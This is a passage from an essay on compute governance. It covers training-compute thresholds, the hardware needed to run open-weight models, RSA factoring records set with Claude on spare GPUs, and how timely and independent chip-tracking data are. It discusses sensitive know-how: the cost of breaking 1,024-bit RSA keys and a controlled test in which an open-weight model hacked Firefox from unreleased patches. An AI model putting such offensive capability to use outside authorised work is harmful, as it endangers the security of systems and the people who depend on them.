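The main defence of thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, came before Ord's essay. It argued that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler accepted that it is an imperfect measure of risk and said regulators should combine it with other measures. The AI Act already lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic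 risk.

Ord also explains why an inference threshold would be hard to write. Training compute is a fixed property of a model, but inference compute depends on how each person uses the model, so a limit that included inference would regulate uses instead of models. Ord considers a lower threshold, perhaps $10^{24}$, for models that developers have trained to benefit from long reasoning, but thinks it would make the rules more complicated and less clear.

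Training runs have grown well beyond the size of GPT-4's, though part of Ord's argument assumed they would stay near it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, 50 times the EU threshold. Training thresholds therefore still catch leading models, which is what Heim and Koessler wanted from them. But Ord is right that they don't account for what happens after training. A model may pass its safety tests with a small inference budget and become more capable a year later, when its developer has four times as many chips. Testing models at several inference budgets would help, and data on developers' chips would indicate which budgets are realistic.

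Ord also points out that heavier inference limits how widely anyone can use a new model at first. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. A developer's chips therefore limit how many agents it can run with a given amount of inference each, and a training record can't show that limit.

### Who can run a downloaded model

Chip holdings matter for diffusion because some developers let anyone download their models' weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores to estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four months in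 June. The gap in hacking skills was still six to seven months in October.

Kimi K3.1 Pro probably needs similar hardware to the earlier Kimi K3, because Moonshot may have kept the same core design, as it appears to have done between K2.5 and K2.6. Featherless AI's *How to run Kimi K3 locally* gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. The weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, nearly 20 times the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100.

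AMD ran K3 on eight of its MI355X chips. The cloud company Hyperstack used 32 H100s, a set it rents out for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. Northflank, another cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving the model to customers.

Thousands of companies and universities could pay for 32 H100s, but far fewer could run a million agents. A group of 100,000 H100s is equivalent to more than 3,000 of these 32-chip systems. Once a model's weights are public, chip data are therefore a poor guide to who can use it at all, but a much better guide to who can use it on a large scale. Ord makes a related point about weights that a developer keeps private. If running a model costs far more than training it, someone who steals the weights still has to find the chips to run it.

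A given capability also needs less hardware over time. *Epoch AI's top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Export controls on data-centre chips could therefore delay small-scale use of a capability by only months. They could limit large-scale use for longer, because a country with few chips can run fewer copies of a model, even if each copy fits on one card.

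### Factoring large numbers on idle GPUs

RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can find the two prime numbers that multiply to make a much larger number. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was RSA-250, which has 829 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record was then broken twice in 16 days.

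Eric Lu of the AI start-up Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260. He suggested, perhaps jokingly, that he had used pencil and paper, and Hall's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* initially reported that AI seemed to have played no part. But kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* credits GPUs and AI agents. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*).

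To factor RSA-896, Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. A Japanese summary of Weis's account, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), adds that Claude scheduled the work on up to 2,048 GPUs as a low-priority job between Anthropic's regular jobs, and that the underlying algorithm was no faster than before.

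Using thirty GPU-years in ten days is equivalent to running about 1,100 GPUs continuously. If each counts as one H100, that was less than 0.1% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Renting them at $2 per GPU-hour would have cost about $530,000. The project needed no new training run. Anthropic already had the chips, and Claude did programming work that might otherwise have taken specialists much longer.

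The standard formula for the running time of this method gives a rough idea of what larger chip holdings could achieve. For a number $n$,

$$\text{work} \propto \exp\left(1.92\,(\ln n)^{1/3}(\ln\ln n)^{2/3}\right)$$

The formula implies that RSA-260 takes about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-250, close to the factor of three that one of the researchers behind the 2020 record gave Hall. A 1,024-bit key would take about 900 GPU-years, or about 30 times as much work as Weis's number, so an organisation with 10,000 similar GPUs could break one in about a month. A 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years, far beyond anyone's chip holdings.

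In this case, an inventory of chips would have helped identify who could break older keys. A list of training runs wouldn't have helped, and token counts wouldn't have shown the calculation either, because most of the GPU time went to factoring rather than running Claude.

### Changes that chip counts miss

Better software can raise capability on the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of that decline comes from cheaper chips and lower profit margins, but even the 9-fold decline is much larger than the roughly threefold growth in the world's AI compute during 2025.

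One such improvement is speculative decoding. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass instead of generating tokens one at a time. Epoch AI estimates that this raises a system's total output by 60–100%. A company that switched it on could run up to twice as many agents with no change in its chip count.

Companies can also move chips from one purpose to another. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and a large share ran the systems that choose which posts and advertisements to show. If Meta moved a tenth of its chips to its AI laboratory, the laboratory would gain 170,000 H100e without Meta buying chips or constructing a building. Counting idle chips overstates what a company is doing now, but Weis's project is an example of how quickly someone can put them to use.

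Some dangerous uses need very few chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It studied security patches that hadn't yet reached users and worked out how to attack the flaws they fixed. At $2 per chip per hour, $1,000 would rent 32 H100s for about 16 hours. No estimate of national or company chip holdings is precise enough to detect such a small amount of computing.

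Such an ability doesn't immediately lead to widespread harm. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced cyber incidents. But a survey of the public could easily miss a few serious attacks on companies or governments.

National totals also don't show changes within a country. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX, it gained about 280,000 H100e, but the American total stayed the same. A national total doesn't show how many companies own the chips or whether foreign customers are renting some of them.

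### How old the figures are on publication

A warning also has to arrive in time. The table compares the end of the period each source covers with its publication date. The last column shows how much the world's total compute would grow between those dates if it doubled every nine months, which is slower than it grew in 2025.

| Source | Covers up to | Published | Delay | Growth in the meantime |
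|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom TPU shipments | September 2026 | November 4, 2026 | 1 month | 9% |
| Nvidia figures in the first AI Chip Sales data | October 2025 | January 8, 2026 | 2 months | 20% |
| AI Chip Imports | June 2026 | October 27, 2026 | 4 months | 35% |
| AI Chip Users | December 2025 | September 9, 2026 | 8 months | 90% |
| Malaysian trade gap | December 2025 | September 17, 2026 | 9 months | 95% |
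| Supermicro indictment | May 2025 | March 2026 | 10 months | 115% |

The delay matters most when tracking individual developers, because their compute can grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, OpenAI had about 2.6 times the published estimate of 1.74 million H100e on the day that estimate came out.

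A two-month-old sales figure can still serve as a warning because chips usually take one or two quarters to go into service, so many of those sold may not be running yet. The figures for developers don't give this advance warning because they include only chips already available for use.

### Early and late signals

Component orders are among the earliest signs of new capacity. Wafer orders could give six to nine months' notice before a chip is in use, counting the 12 weeks between wafer and sale and the time for installation. Construction can give a year or more of notice, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes it as an early, concrete signal of how fast development capacity is growing. Neither signal guarantees that chips will arrive on time. Companies can stockpile parts, and Colossus 2 reached one gigawatt two to four months later than Epoch AI had expected.

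Dean's forecast is a useful test of these early signals because he based much of it on suppliers' plans for chip packaging and memory. In April 2025 he predicted that the world would have 18 million H100e by the end of the year, and Epoch AI later estimated 20 million. The forecast came this close because two errors partly cancelled out. Dean started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 6.7 million, and he expected the total to roughly double, while Epoch AI's estimates show that it tripled. Suppliers' plans gave roughly the right scale but too slow a rate of growth, even though Dean had assumed that suppliers would expand faster than they said.

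GPU rental prices react almost immediately to a shortage, so a price rise can reveal one long before companies' financial accounts do. It doesn't identify who is buying, though. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, and suggested that OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth was the most likely cause.

Company accounts come out later and can miss a new generation of chips at first. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had started shipping its Rubin chips by late October 2026, but its latest accounts still showed no sales of them.

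Indictments are the slowest signal, and their timing depends on investigators as well as smugglers. A year with many new cases may follow a surge in smuggling or the hiring of more government agents. Indictments are better for correcting old estimates than for detecting a new shipment.

### Indicators that share the same evidence

Many of these indicators use the same evidence, so a warning may be less reliable than it seems when several of them move together. Errors in Epoch AI's sales data carry over to its ownership data and to its estimate of how many tokens the world can produce, which is calculated by multiplying output per rack by the number of racks sold.

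Pilz and colleagues estimated that the list of clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* has 10–20% coverage by comparing the list with public estimates of chip production and sales. Using that percentage to scale up the list would therefore reproduce those estimates, not give an independent total.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much such overlap matters. If $n$ equally reliable indicators have errors with an average correlation of $r$, they are worth as much as

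$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, five indicators are worth 2.8. With a correlation of 0.8, they are worth only 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation between the public chip datasets, so these values are only examples.

Shared evidence can also produce a false alarm. Amazon's Trainium disclosure lowered Epoch AI's world total, although the actual number of chips had not fallen. An upward correction would now raise the estimates of sales and ownership at the same time. Analysts who didn't check the revision notes could mistake this for a sudden build-up confirmed by two datasets.
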